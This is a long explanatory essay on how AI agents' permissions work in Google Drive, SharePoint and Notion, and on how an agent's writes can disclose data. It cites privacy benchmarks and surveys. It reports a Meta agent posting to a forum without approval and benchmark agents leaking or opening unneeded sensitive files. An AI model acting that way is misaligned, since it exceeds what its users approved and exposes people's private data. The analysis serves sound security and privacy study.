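When a connection has access to a Notion page, that access extends to the pages nested under it, for both reading and writing. According to Notion's instructions, the person adding a connection confirms that it can access all the child pages, so Ana would be reminded how far the access extends, but Ben wouldn't.

Ben could make his exception on the salary page itself, because every Notion page has its own settings. He would open the page's ••• menu, find the connection and choose "Disconnect", which would also end the connection's access to any pages nested under that one. He would need full access to the page, the level that also lets people share it. On the Enterprise plan, workspace owners can reserve the ability to disconnect for themselves, according to Notion's *Add & manage connections*.

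An internal connection also has its own identity in the workspace, and Notion's *Internal connections* warns that it keeps its access to a page even after the person who shared that page has left. If Ana changed jobs, the agent could keep reading Northwind, including pages her successor added without knowing the agent had access.

#### When child pages don't inherit

Some users have found that a Notion connection couldn't reach items nested under a page they had shared with it. Gumloop, which makes a tool for building AI agents, tells customers to share a database separately even if they have already shared the page that contains it. Gumloop describes this as a deliberate limit in Notion, but that seems to conflict with Notion's statement that access to a page extends to its children.

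*Notion integrations for child databases not always work and require manual restriction*, a post on the forum of the automation tool n8n, describes inconsistent access to Notion databases through an inherited connection. A user had added a connection to a page with two databases on it, but n8n often failed to list them. Removing the inherited connection from a database and adding it again by hand fixed the problem for that database. A couple of hours later, both databases were available without further changes, but new ones were missing again.

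The n8n case looks more like a delay than a missing permission. The user who reported it could see the inherited connection on the database and had to remove it before adding it back, so Notion had apparently passed the access down but n8n had failed to find the database. This is a guess from one report, and it doesn't explain Gumloop's advice.

Whatever the cause, these failures are not reliable protection. If Ben put the salaries in a new database and the agent couldn't find it that afternoon, the agent might well find it by evening. Someone who tests an agent's reach by asking it to look for a page should repeat the test later, since one failed search is weak evidence that the agent can't reach the page.

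#### Where to look for an agent

In Notion, Custom Agents have their own permissions and appear alongside people in the Share menu of every page they can access, according to Notion's *Custom Agents Sharing and Permissions*. The page's owner can remove an agent there, even without access to the agent itself. If Ana's agent were a Custom Agent, Ben could find it by clicking "Share" on the Northwind page.

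For ordinary connections, Notion directs people to the ••• menu instead. In *Notion integration (Database / Page)*, another post on the n8n forum, a user had shared a database with a connection and was puzzled that the connection didn't appear under "Share". The user was also getting an invalid token error, so the setup may have had other faults, but the missing name fits Notion's instructions. Ben could open the Share menu, see only colleagues he knows and wrongly conclude that no software can read the page.

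Checking both menus would still miss an agent that uses a member's personal access token, which a member can create to let a program act with their permissions. Notion says nobody needs to share pages with a bot in that case, so an agent using Ana's token could read whatever she can without being listed separately on the page.

### The three services compared

| | Google Drive | SharePoint | Notion |
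| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| What a grant at the top covers | Everything below, except limited-access folders and some older files | Everything below that still inherits; the Share button also reaches items that don't | The page and everything nested under it, though users report gaps with databases |
| How to make an exception | Turn on limited access for a subfolder | Stop inheritance on a library, folder or file | Disconnect the agent's connection from a nested page |
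| Withholding one file | Only by moving it into a limited-access folder | Possible, but a later folder share can undo it | Possible, because each page has its own settings |
| Who can make an exception | The folder's owner, and editors if the owner allows it; managers in a shared drive | Owners and administrators; anyone who shares an item also breaks its inheritance | People with full access to the page, unless an Enterprise workspace reserves this for its owners |
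| Removing the agent at the top | Doesn't affect access that someone gave it directly on a limited-access folder | Removes it from the items below as well | Ends the access that nested pages inherit |
| Whether a contributor can see the agent | Yes, if it has its own account on the sharing list; no, if it signs in as a colleague | Hard for an app: no notification, and sometimes no entry on the folder | Custom Agents under "Share"; connections under •••; no entry for a personal token |

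## Whose permissions the agent uses

So far Ana's agent has had its own Google account. She could instead have let it work through hers. The agent would then have delegated access, meaning it acts for a signed-in user and can't exceed that user's permissions. An agent with its own identity has its own permissions, whoever is using it.

The agent can open Ben's spreadsheet either way, because Ana can open it too. The choice affects how much the agent can reach outside Northwind and who else can learn what it has read.

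### How Microsoft Graph calculates access

Microsoft Graph is the programming interface that apps use to reach SharePoint, OneDrive and other Microsoft services. For apps that have one of the "Selected" scopes, Microsoft publishes the rough order of steps its servers follow to decide whether to allow a request. When someone gives such an app access to a resource, SharePoint stores the app's ID, the resource and the role.

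Suppose an administrator has given an assistant the "read" role on Northwind, and the assistant now asks to open the salary spreadsheet:

1. The servers look at the type of token. An application-only token means that no user is present. A delegated token represents a signed-in user as well as the app.
2. They look for a record of the app on the spreadsheet or on something that contains it. The spreadsheet has none, but the Northwind folder does.
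3. If the token is application-only, the servers check whether the app's role allows the operation. "Read" covers opening the file, so it opens. A request to change a salary would fail.
4. If the token is delegated, the servers also work out what the user may do with the spreadsheet, and they allow only what both the app and the user may do.

In symbols, with ∩ meaning "in both sets":

$$\text{effective}_{\text{delegated}} = \text{app} \cap \text{user} \qquad\qquad \text{effective}_{\text{own identity}} = \text{app}$$

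Each set of permissions contains pairs of a file and an action, such as "read the budget". Ana can read and edit the budget but the assistant can only read it, so the two sets share only the permission to read it.

An intersection can be as large as the smaller of its two sets, but no larger. The table below uses invented numbers. The company has 200,000 files, of which Northwind holds 340. Ana can open 12,000 of the company's files, and Dana, the new colleague who can't open Northwind, can open 3,000.

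| What the administrator approved | Files the assistant can read when Ana asks | When Dana asks |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Delegated, Northwind only | 340 | 0 |
| Delegated, Files.Read.All | 12,000 | 3,000 |
| Application-only, Northwind only | 340 | 340 |
| Application-only, Files.Read.All | 200,000 | 200,000 |

Microsoft considers application-only access riskier and prefers delegated access where possible. Dana's case in the table supports that, since Dana learns about Northwind only through an application-only assistant. (Graph doesn't check who is asking in that case, though the app's developer could add a check.) For Ana, delegated access can expose more. An assistant with its own identity and access to one folder can read 340 files, while one that signs in as her under the broad scope can read 12,000, any of which could end up in a weekly summary.

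The top row is the safest option but takes the most work, because an administrator must give the app a role on each folder and each person must sign in. A general-purpose assistant is supposed to find things wherever they are, so the people setting one up have a reason to choose the broad scope.

Delegated access also protects Dana's colleagues only if the person who signed in is the person who reads the answers. If Ana connects an agent with her own login and adds it to a team chat, Graph still applies Ana's permissions no matter who types the question. Dana would then get answers from Ana's 12,000 files, which is worse than anything in the third row.

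### BudgetBot

Notion offers both arrangements. Its ordinary assistant, Notion AI, has the same access as the person using it. A Custom Agent has only the access that people give it, and does not inherit any from its creator or the person using it.

Notion explains the difference with a hypothetical finance team that builds a Custom Agent called BudgetBot. The team lets it read private pages containing budget templates, approval workflows and spending guidelines, then allows department leads to use it. The leads can't open those pages, but they can ask BudgetBot about them and get anything from a quick summary to the full text. If the agent also has write access, they can have it edit pages they can't open.

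Restrictions on individual database rows also fail when the agent has broader access than the person asking. If a lead may see only the marketing rows of a spending table but BudgetBot can see them all, BudgetBot can tell the lead what engineering spends.

Removing someone from a page doesn't necessarily end their access to its contents. Notion acknowledges that a person who loses direct access to a private page may still get information from it through an agent that can read it. The owner has to take the page away from the agent, or take the agent away from the person. So the audience of a Notion page is larger than the people on its list:

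$$\text{audience}(\text{page}) = \text{readers}(\text{page}) \cup \text{users of every agent that can read the page}$$

The page's Share menu shows BudgetBot but not who can use it. That information is in the agent's own settings, which the page's owner may not be able to open.

Giving an agent view access to a page requires only view access to that page. Someone who can read a page but can't share it could apparently widen its audience by adding it to their own Custom Agent and sharing the agent.

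BudgetBot gives the leads information they need, and a finance team that had to share every page individually might well share a whole section of the workspace and forget about it. Administrators can also see a full history of what the agent did. But BudgetBot isn't a reliable way to give people answers while withholding the documents, because there is no permission check between the agent reading a page and answering. An instruction to give only summaries works only as long as the model follows it. Notion advises people to share an agent as though they were sharing everything it can see, which seems right.

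Anyone who can edit a Custom Agent can also read all the chats that people have had with it. If a lead asks BudgetBot how much it would cost to cut two posts, its editors can read about the plan.

### Hardy's confused deputy

Programmers ran into this problem long before language models. In the 1970s, the company Tymshare rented out time on its computers, and customers could run its compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute. Hardy's 1988 essay *The Confused Deputy* describes how a customer destroyed the company's billing records with the compiler.

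The compiler collected statistics on how people used the programming language and saved them in a directory called SYSX, so the operators gave it permission to write to any file there. The billing records were in the same directory. Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The customer did not have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite it.

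Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it acted on authority from two sources, its own licence and the customer who ran it, and had no way to specify which to use for each file. It should have used its licence to save statistics and the customer's rights to save debugging output, in which case the request would have failed.

The compiler needed one file, but the operators gave it a licence for the whole directory. Ana did the same when she made the agent an editor of Northwind to get one document a week. Hardy asks whether the programmers would have to modify the compiler every time someone added a file to SYSX. He says the code was correct when they wrote it and became wrong when the operators added the licence, though nobody could have seen that without checking every place where the compiler wrote a file.

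BudgetBot fits the story less neatly. It acts only on its own authority, so it can't confuse two sources of authority. The finance team also wants the leads to get answers, so nobody has been tricked when a lead asks about the spending guidelines. But if someone later nests a page about redundancies under one that BudgetBot can read, a lead who asks about next year's staffing benefits from a permission that the finance team granted for something else. BudgetBot's permissions don't distinguish that request from one about the spending guidelines.

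Tymshare's first repair was a new system call that let a program "switch hats" to state which authority it was using. An agent with delegated access resembles a program that can wear only the user's hat. Hardy found that some programs needed more than two hats, and argued instead for capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and authorise the holder to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would give it another for the debugging output. The customer had no capability for the billing file, so could not have given one to the compiler.

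*Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a post by Semgrep, which sells code security tools, recommends capabilities for AI agents on the same grounds. They would suit the weekly summary, because Ana could hand the agent the notes, the schedule and the budget without ever giving it access to the salaries. They work badly for searches, because someone who asks an agent to find everything about staff costs can't hand over files they haven't found yet. And if Ana got tired of choosing files and handed over a capability for the whole folder, the agent could open Ben's spreadsheet again.

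### Does Copilot expose anything new?

When each person signs in for themselves, the deputy problem largely goes away, but permissions that were already too wide stay too wide. People have long argued about this with Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software.

Microsoft says that Copilot accesses only data the individual user is authorised to access. In its documentation for an earlier version, Microsoft set the threshold at "at least view permissions".

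The argument reached a wider audience through a TikTok sketch by Kyler Cheatham, which People Matters describes in an article based on Fortune's reporting. An employee asks Copilot to help prepare her performance goals. Copilot finds a confidential restructuring document and tells her that her job may end in February. The sketch is fiction, but it is consistent with Microsoft's account if someone had shared the document with a group that happened to include her.

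Microsoft has a good case. If a redundancy plan is open to the whole company, a malicious employee could find it through an ordinary search, even with Copilot turned off. The fault is in the sharing, which the company can fix, and fixing it protects the document from everyone who shouldn't see it. Microsoft openly calls oversharing one of the most common risks organisations face when deploying Copilot, and publishes a phased plan for reducing it.

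The critics reply that the effort of finding these files used to protect them. In a July 2026 commentary, SC Media argues that obscurity worked as a control in practice, though it concedes that this "was never real security". Half a department might technically have had access to an old finance folder, but someone had to know it existed and dig through hundreds of files to find it. Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the AI security company Zenity, told Fortune that the designers of permission systems assumed enough friction would put off curious humans, whereas "agents don't get frustrated or tired".

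As a hypothetical example, if 400 employees can open a forgotten restructuring plan and one in 1,000 would stumble on it by hand in any year, the company should expect 0.4 discoveries a year. If each employee sends Copilot 10 prompts a day for 220 working days, and one prompt in 200,000 brings up the plan, those 880,000 prompts would lead to 4.4 discoveries a year. That is eleven times as many, with no change to anybody's permissions. The real rates could be very different, and the gap would probably be smaller in a company with a good search engine.

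The calculation leaves out another way that effort protected files. A person who digs through hundreds of files knows that they are snooping, and most people would rather not. When an assistant does the searching, that reluctance no longer protects the file, because the user may only want help with her goals, like the employee in the sketch.

I think both sides are right about the part they emphasise, and they disagree less than they appear to, since both want companies to clean up their permissions. They still disagree about whether switching on an assistant is itself a change that a company has to prepare for. The critics are right that it is, partly because Microsoft's own deployment plan is based on the same view. Microsoft also gives administrators ways to hide sites from Copilot, which would make little sense if the assistant added no exposure.

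Bargury compares keeping sensitive data away from agents to Whac-a-Mole and recommends detecting misuse quickly instead. He says he has seen many cases of agents revealing material information to the wrong employees, but the article gives no names or count, and his company sells monitoring for agents.

Microsoft has also acknowledged that Copilot summarised confidentially labelled emails in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders, even though data protection policies should have stopped it. Microsoft said that it had fixed the fault. This wasn't oversharing, because the emails were the users' own and Copilot stayed within their permissions. The fault was in the separate safeguard based on labels.

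### Connectors that keep a copy

In Microsoft's calculation, the service that holds the file checks every request. Some connectors instead copy files into their own index beforehand to make searches fast, and use a copy of the permissions to decide who may see a result.

Notion AI's connector for Google Drive is one of these. Notion turns the files into embeddings, lists of numbers that allow text to be searched by meaning, and stores them with an outside database company. The first copy usually takes about 36 hours, then new content arrives about once an hour. When the organisation creates another shared drive, the connector includes it automatically unless an administrator has changed the setting. The same thing happened to Ben's spreadsheet, but here the approval covers whole drives that don't exist yet.

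A copy of the permissions can be out of date. Employees who use Rovo, Atlassian's assistant, normally each connect their own Google account. An administrator can remove this step by turning on a setting called "Allow users to see results without connecting their account", which makes Rovo rely on permissions it has synced from Drive. Changes to permissions may then take up to 24 hours to show, according to Atlassian's *Connect Google Drive to Teamwork Graph*. If Ana removed Dana from a folder at nine in the morning, Drive would start refusing Dana almost at once, but Rovo might answer her questions about the folder until nine the next day. Atlassian's *How Teamwork Graph connector permissions are kept in sync* lists what happens after Rovo syncs a new restriction on a document, but not what happens during the delay.

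Microsoft's connectors, which bring outside content into Copilot, have had the same delay. Microsoft warned that permission changes might take up to 24 hours to appear and that the connectors updated permissions only during a full crawl, a complete pass through the source. By default, according to Microsoft, the Google Drive connector ran a full crawl once a day but collected changed content every 15 minutes.

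Put those two intervals together and the "new enemy" problem from Google's Zanzibar paper comes back, with hours in place of seconds. Suppose the full crawl runs at midnight:

- At 9:00, Ana removes Dana from a Google Drive folder.
- At 10:00, Ben types the team's salaries into a budget that was already in it.
- By 10:15, the connector has picked up the new text.
- Until the next full crawl, Copilot may still apply the old list, and Dana can ask about the salaries.

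Ben did everything in the right order and waited an hour to be safe.

Microsoft has since made connectors sync permissions more often between full crawls. The Microsoft 365 Roadmap's *Support permission sync missed in incremental crawl* (2025) listed general release for July 2026, and Microsoft marked the change as launched that October. The entry gives no new maximum delay, so an administrator who needs one would have to measure it by removing a test user's access to a file and repeating that user's search until the file no longer appears.

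Products that copy files must also decide how to handle those that anyone with the link can open. Notion shows such a file only to people who have already opened it. Atlassian lets teammates find a link-only file if the link appears somewhere that Rovo can read, such as a Slack message. By default, Microsoft makes Google Drive files that anyone can access visible to every Microsoft 365 user in the organisation. Each company would probably treat Ana's "For client" drafts differently, and she'd be unlikely to know which rule applied.

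The data platform Databricks says its Notion connector copies pages without recording who can view them. An agent working from that copy would have no way to know that a page had been private.

OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* states that synced access is no longer available in ChatGPT, whether an administrator or an individual set it up, and that members connect Google Drive for live access instead. With live access, Google checks each request when ChatGPT makes it, so ChatGPT doesn't rely on an old list of permissions.

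### What companies have measured

Nearly all the figures on this subject come from companies that sell products to address the problem. They're still useful when reported with the sample and the wording of the question.

In September 2026, Syskit, which sells software for managing permissions in Microsoft 365, published a survey of 327 IT and security decision-makers at US and UK organisations with at least 500 employees. The research firm Censuswide conducted it between May and July. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 76% of organisations had deployed or piloted an AI tool on their Microsoft 365 data, while 43% of respondents had completed a thorough review of permissions beforehand. Only 22% had a formal policy on what agents may access. The survey also found that 9% let an agent inherit the full permissions of whoever deployed it, which would give Dana access to all of Ana's files if others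 can use the agent.

Even with a random sample, the 43% would be uncertain by five or six percentage points either way. Two answers in Syskit's *State of M365 governance report 2026* (2026) are more interesting. Of those surveyed, 91% were confident that AI would show users only content they are authorised to see, and 58% admitted that confidential content was open to departments that shouldn't see it. Both answers can be true if the permissions themselves are too wide, though Syskit presents them as a gap between confidence and reality.

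A second seller, ShareGate, surveyed more than 850 IT and security leaders in the US, Canada and Europe. In *Nearly 1 in 3 Organizations Report AI-Driven Data Exposure Incidents*, 51% had completed an organisation-wide governance review since turning on Microsoft's AI tools. Syskit asked about reviews before the tools were turned on, so the two figures don't show a trend, but the general picture is more believable because both are around half.

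Between 26 May and 3 June 2026, 1Password, which is building access controls for AI agents, ran an online survey of 1,000 full-time employees of US firms with at least 250 staff. Half of the respondents worked in IT or security and half were developers. Atwell (2026), in *1Password's research finds AI agent adoption is outpacing governance*, reports that agents reach unapproved data at 41% of organisations, and that they access about twice as much as people have approved.

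Both numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. The 41% is a share of the employees surveyed, some of whom may work for the same firm. The "twice as much" comes from a chart that compares the types of data agents are allowed to access with the types they can access in practice. It doesn't measure the number of files. Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* presents it as the amount of data agents "touched", which the chart doesn't support. A third of the IT and security respondents had no idea how many agents or other non-human accounts their company used, and Atwell concedes that nobody can offer more than a best guess about what agents access.

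Jason Meller of 1Password told Help Net Security that whoever authorised an agent's access should be responsible for what the agent does with it, regardless of who typed the prompt. Under that rule, the finance team is responsible for BudgetBot, so it has good reason to check BudgetBot's list of pages now and then.

The largest number comes from Material Security, which sells protection for Google Workspace and Microsoft 365. *Already Inside* (2026), which uses the company's own monitoring data rather than people's estimates, counted more than 475 million sensitive files in the Google Drives of 159 organisations, an average of nearly 3 million each. When the company launched a Drive security product in October, its press release described these as files that third-party AI tools "had access to" (Material Security, 2026).

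The underlying report counts sensitive files and, separately, the 978 apps that employees had connected to their accounts. It doesn't match the files to the apps, so it doesn't show how many of the files any particular app could open or did open. Most of the apps have no public name, and the report doesn't show that they are AI tools. According to its chart notes, the "top application", with 152,085 users, is a compilation of many unidentified private apps. About 375 million of the files, or 79%, are source code, which often contains passwords but is very different from the payroll records most readers will picture. The 7.8 million payroll files are still an alarming number.

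Regalado (2026), in *AI Didn't Wait for Your Policy*, adds that an AI tool keeps the access it had when the employee approved it, even if the company later tightens its sharing settings. This is true of the approval, which lasts until someone revokes it, but wrong about the files, at least for a tool that reads Drive live. Such a tool loses access to a file as soon as the employee does, and only a tool that had already copied the file would still have it.

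## How an agent's write becomes a disclosure

The agent can read the salaries in Ben's spreadsheet without revealing them to anyone outside the project. Carol, the client, learns them only if the agent writes about them somewhere she can look. A new file in Google Drive inherits its folder's permissions, so anyone with access to the folder can read the file, no matter what the agent read to write it.

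Suppose Ana asks for a weekly summary that Carol can follow:

1. The agent searches "Northwind project" for recent changes and finds the meeting notes, the budget and the salary spreadsheet.
2. It opens all three, as its editor role allows.
3. It writes that staff costs are over budget because the new analyst earns £68,000.
4. It saves the summary in "For client", since the summary is for the client.
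5. Google applies the permissions of "For client" to the new file, so anyone with the link can read it.

The agent never used share_file, the tool for changing who has access, so the summary would still have reached Carol if Ana's administrator had switched that tool off. Searching for recent changes to sharing settings probably wouldn't help either, because the last change was weeks earlier, when Ana opened "For client" to anyone with the link.

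### Working out who is newly exposed

The people who can learn something new from a write are those who can open the destination but couldn't open the sources:

$$\text{newly exposed} = \text{audience}(\text{destination}) \setminus \text{audience}(\text{sources})$$

The backslash means "leaving out". For the salary figure in the weekly summary, it works out like this:

| | Ana | Ben | The agent | Carol | Anyone else with the link |
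| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Can open the salary spreadsheet | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Can open "For client" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Newly exposed | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Nobody can list the people in the last column, who may include strangers if a search engine lists the folder.

A summary usually draws on several files, and then it matters how audience(sources) combines them. Suppose the agent also used a draft from "For client", which Carol can already read. If audience(sources) meant everyone who can read at least one source, it would include Carol, and the formula would wrongly clear her. It has to mean the people who can read every source:

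$$\text{audience}(\text{sources}) = \text{audience}(s_1) \cap \text{audience}(s_2) \cap \dots \cap \text{audience}(s_n)$$

Carol can read the draft but not the spreadsheet, so she isn't in the intersection and still counts as newly exposed.

The answer is an upper limit, because the agent may open a file and use nothing from it. But a summary can give away more than it seems to, even if the agent leaves out names and reports only totals. Suppose it writes one week that the project's four staff cost £212,000 a year, and the next week that five staff cost £280,000. Carol can subtract the first figure from the second to learn that the new analyst is paid £68,000.

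The people who can read a folder can also change over time. Google says that when someone shares a folder with a space in Google Chat, its messaging service, people who join the space later also gain access to the folder. If Ana shared "For client" with a space she uses with Carol's company, a new member of the space could read every old summary in the folder.

Restricting access to the source does not restrict access to the summary. If Ben noticed the problem and moved his spreadsheet into a limited-access folder, any colleague who lost access to the spreadsheet could still read the summary, so the number of newly exposed readers would go up.

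### Creating, copying, moving and commenting

People sometimes share a file deliberately by choosing where to put it. In *Google docs sharing option*, IdoPuter asked other users of the automation service Make how to create a Google Doc that everyone with the link could edit. One reply suggested creating the document in a folder that was already shared, so that anyone with access to the folder could open it. This works well, and the agent shares its file the same way, by accident, when it writes to "For client".

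| What the agent does | Who can read the result |
| :- | :- |
| Creates a file in a folder | Everyone who can read the folder |
| Copies a file into a folder | Everyone who can read the folder, plus whoever made the copy |
| Moves a file into a folder | Everyone who can read the new folder, plus anyone named on the file itself |
| Adds text to an existing file | Everyone who can read that file |
| Comments on a file | Everyone who can read that file's comments |
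| Adds a subpage to a Notion page | Normally everyone who can read the page above it |

Google's developer guide *Create file* explains that when an app creates a file for a signed-in user, that user owns the file. An agent signed in as Ana would therefore produce a summary that Ana owns, and Carol would have little reason to suspect that Ana hadn't written or checked it. If the app uses a service account, which is an account for software, that account owns the file and keeps it in its own storage. Nobody else, including Ana, can see the file there unless someone shares it, so whoever sets up the agent has to give it a shared folder to write in.

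According to Google, a copied file belongs to whoever copied it and doesn't keep the original's sharing settings. A copy in a shared folder inherits that folder's permissions. Suppose Ben had kept his spreadsheet in a limited-access folder that only he and Ana could open. An agent signed in as Ana could copy it into "Northwind project", and everyone with access to that folder could then open the copy. An owner can restrict who may copy a file, but the agent could still read the figures and type them into a new one.

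If an app doesn't say where a copy should go, Drive puts it in the same folder as the original, provided the app can see that folder. An agent might reasonably copy last week's client summary to use as a template for this week's. Unless it names another folder, the copy goes into "For client", where Carol can read the unfinished draft while the agent is still deciding what to leave out.

An app that copies a document, spreadsheet or presentation in Drive can also copy its open comments, but not its resolved ones. If Ben had left a comment on a draft saying that a colleague's contract was ending in May, the comment could end up in the client's copy.

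**Moving.** When the agent moves a file, it exposes the whole file, including every tab of a spreadsheet. An agent tidying Northwind might file a spreadsheet called "Client staffing costs" under "For client" because the names match. The agent wouldn't have written anything, so a check on its text wouldn't catch the mistake. Moving the file back would end Carol's access to it, but she would keep any copy she had downloaded.

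An agent that edits a document may explain the change in a comment, and the explanation can reveal more than the edit. For example, the comment "Updated from the salary spreadsheet" reveals that such a spreadsheet exists. Google separates permission to read comments from permission to read the file, so a comment may reach fewer people than the document does, but it would be unwise for an agent to rely on this without knowing who can read the comments.

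**Adding a subpage.** Notion users can publish a page on the web, and the pages nested under it normally inherit its access. An agent that keeps its working notes under a published page should therefore treat them as public until someone has checked. A person who publishes a finished project page may not realise that an agent is still adding to it.

### A sharing switch that was off

One Make user had the same problem without using a language model. Whenever the company's sales software recorded a new deal, the user's automation created a customer folder with ten subfolders. The customer could open the main folder, but two of the subfolders were supposed to be private. The user set "Share Folder" to no for those two, but Drive still showed them as open to anyone.

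Make's *Google Drive modules* explains that anyone with the link can open a new folder when the link-sharing option is on, and that otherwise the link "works for the owners only". The link is limited to the owners only if the parent folder is private, because the new folder inherits the parent's permissions even when the option is off and Make adds none of its own.

The user's report doesn't include the main folder's settings, but a main folder open to anyone with the link would explain the result. The simplest fix is to create the two private folders somewhere else. Google's limited access setting would also work if the automation can turn it on.

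An AI agent could easily make the same mistake. If it creates a folder with sharing off and the connector reports success, the agent could reasonably tell Ana that the folder is private. Make has a separate module that lists a folder's permissions, which can reveal the problem. But the module returns only ten permissions by default, so if the list is long, it might miss the entry that gives everyone access.

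### What happened at Meta

In March 2026, an agent at Meta posted something without permission, and company data then became visible to employees who weren't supposed to see it. The post and the exposure were separate events, so the agent didn't publish the data.

The Information, which saw internal messages and an incident report, reports that a Meta employee asked a technical question on an internal forum. A software engineer used an in-house agent to analyse the question, and the agent posted an answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. Everyone with access to the thread could read the answer, though the engineer might have expected to be its only reader. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the post contained private data.

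Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* reports that the exposure came when the employee who had asked the question followed the agent's advice, which gave some engineers access to systems they weren't allowed to see. Futurism's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* adds that the advice contained inaccurate information, that the access lasted almost two hours, and that Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. Meta's internal report also mentioned other contributing issues but did not specify them. According to Engadget, a source said there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the access or that the data had become public.

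A Meta spokesperson said that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question" and that the engineer who followed the advice could have avoided the problem by checking it. That seems a fair account of the exposure, since a person made the change. It's less convincing about the post, because publishing an answer on a forum goes beyond giving it to one engineer, and the engineer who approved the analysis hadn't approved publishing it.

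If the agent had shown its answer only to the engineer, the engineer might have spotted the error, or might have pasted the answer into the thread anyway. An approval step would have prevented the unapproved post, but perhaps not the bad advice. The Meta case is good evidence that an agent may write to an audience nobody chose, but weak evidence of how often agents leak private data that way, because this agent apparently didn't leak any.

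### Which disclosures are wrong?

The formula for newly exposed readers doesn't show whether a write is a mistake, because Ana wants the summary to tell Carol things that Carol can't look up herself. If the agent reads the internal schedule and writes that the next draft will arrive on Friday, Carol is newly exposed to the delivery date, and nobody objects. The salary, which she shouldn't see, reaches her the same way.

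Contextual integrity, a theory that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004, offers a way to tell these cases apart. It holds that information should flow in the way that people in a given setting expect, and that a flow violates privacy when it breaks those expectations. The theory describes a flow with five parameters:

| Parameter | The salary in the client summary | The delivery date in the client summary |
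| :- | :- | :- |
| Data subject (whom it is about) | The new analyst | The project |
| Sender | Ana's agent | Ana's agent |
| Recipient | Carol | Carol |
| Data type | Pay | Schedule |
| Transmission principle (the terms on which it passes) | Ben used it to work out staff costs | Clients hear when work is due |

The sender, the recipient and the access lists on the source files are the same in both columns. Disclosing the salary is wrong because of the kind of information it is and the terms on which Ben was using it. Drive stores neither of these, so only the model, a separate check or a person could catch the problem before the agent saves the file.

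Contextual integrity also covers cases that the formula misses. If the agent put everyone's pay in the weekly notes inside "Northwind project", no one new would see it, because Ana and Ben can both already open the spreadsheet. Ben might still object to having the figures read out at the next meeting.

### Do models take the reader into account?

*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 125 invented workplace tasks, such as reporting to a manager or writing to an outside party. In each task, the agent must search sources such as email, chat and meeting records, then send something to a named recipient. By default, each task involves four pieces of information the recipient needs and four the recipient shouldn't get. A language model, GPT-5.2, simulated the tools and judged what the agent had disclosed.

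They report three figures for each model. The violation rate is the share of tasks in which the agent disclosed at least one sensitive item. Leakage is the share of the sensitive items that it disclosed, and conveyance is the share of the needed items that it passed on. If an agent reveals one of the four sensitive items and three of the four needed ones, that task counts as a violation, with 25% leakage and 75% conveyance. These are the results for six of the nine models:

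| Model | Violation rate | Leakage | Conveyance |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.8% | 6.1% | 53.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.3% | 8.4% | 76.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 25.9% | 12.1% | 94.6% |
| GPT-5 | 27.8% | 11.2% | 93.0% |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 42.6% | 22.0% | 87.7% |
| Grok-3 | 50.9% | 26.7% | 95.0% |

DeepSeek-R1 appears to leak the least, but it passed on barely half of what the recipient needed. Fu and colleagues found that models that conveyed more also tended to leak more, with a moderate correlation of about 0.4. The table has exceptions, such as Qwen-2.5, which leaked almost twice as much as GPT-5 while conveying less.

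Carol's position matches the tasks with an outside recipient, where most models were more careful. GPT-5 violated expectations in 16.7% of those tasks, against 41.7% when the recipient was a colleague at the same level. There were only 25 tasks of each type, so 16.7% is about four tasks. Still, the difference suggests that models limit what they share with outsiders to some extent.

Ordinary requests raised GPT-5's violation rate. The rate rose substantially when the user stressed that the task was important and asked the agent to be thorough. It nearly doubled when the user listed places to look without excluding the sensitive ones, and the agent also conveyed less of the needed information. Ana could make this kind of request by telling the agent to "use everything in the Northwind folder".

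As tasks went from one sensitive and one needed item to twelve of each, GPT-5 disclosed a smaller share of the sensitive items but violated expectations in more tasks. This is a concern for a folder that grows from 40 files to 340, since a single disclosed salary is enough to cause trouble.

Prompting GPT-5 to withhold sensitive information cut the violation rate from 27.8% to 21.3%, but it also cut conveyance from 93.0% to 81.0%. Prompting it to reason about the sender, the recipient and each item reduced violations almost as much, to 22.1%, and kept conveyance higher, at 84.9%. More reasoning effort helped only slightly. Among three sizes of GPT-4.1, the larger models leaked more, which the researchers attribute partly to smaller models overlooking sensitive details in long documents.

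The judge agreed with human labels 83% to 91% of the time, so small differences between models don't mean much. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

### Opening files the task doesn't need

Ana's agent could have written a good summary without opening the salary spreadsheet. In *PrivacyPeek*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents open personal information they don't need. They wrote 1,182 cases in 16 areas, including healthcare and human resources, with no attacker or trick instructions. Before testing any model, they defined the minimum information each task required and made sure an agent could finish the task using only that information.

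In one case, the user asks for `scholarship_report.docx`, a report on a scholarship applicant. A spreadsheet with the same name includes details of the applicant's psychiatric treatment. An agent that also opens the spreadsheet has gone beyond the task, even if it never mentions the treatment.

Unneeded personal information reached all ten agents, in a share of cases ranging from 6.8% for Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, to 52.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. Agents that completed more tasks generally opened more, with a rank correlation of 0.82. But an agent can be useful without reading everything. GPT-5.1 completed 85.7% of the tasks, almost as many as Claude Sonnet 4 (86.5%), and took in unneeded information in only 20.6% of cases.

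Zhang and colleagues define "unneeded" information strictly. It includes anything useful only for confirmation or extra context, so an agent that opens another file to check a figure can count as a failure, even though many people would want it to check. This makes the percentages look worse than they would under a looser standard, though it hardly excuses opening a file of medical details.

Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that Ben shouldn't rely on a "CONFIDENTIAL" label to protect his spreadsheet. In some of their cases, the sensitive information carried a marker of this kind. After the task, the researchers asked each agent a follow-up question designed to draw the information out. Five of the ten agents disclosed it noticeably more often in the marked cases than in the others, and only three disclosed it noticeably less often. The researchers conclude that the marker draws attention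 to the content. That may be right, but they compared marked cases with different, unmarked ones, so other differences between the cases could explain some of the gap.

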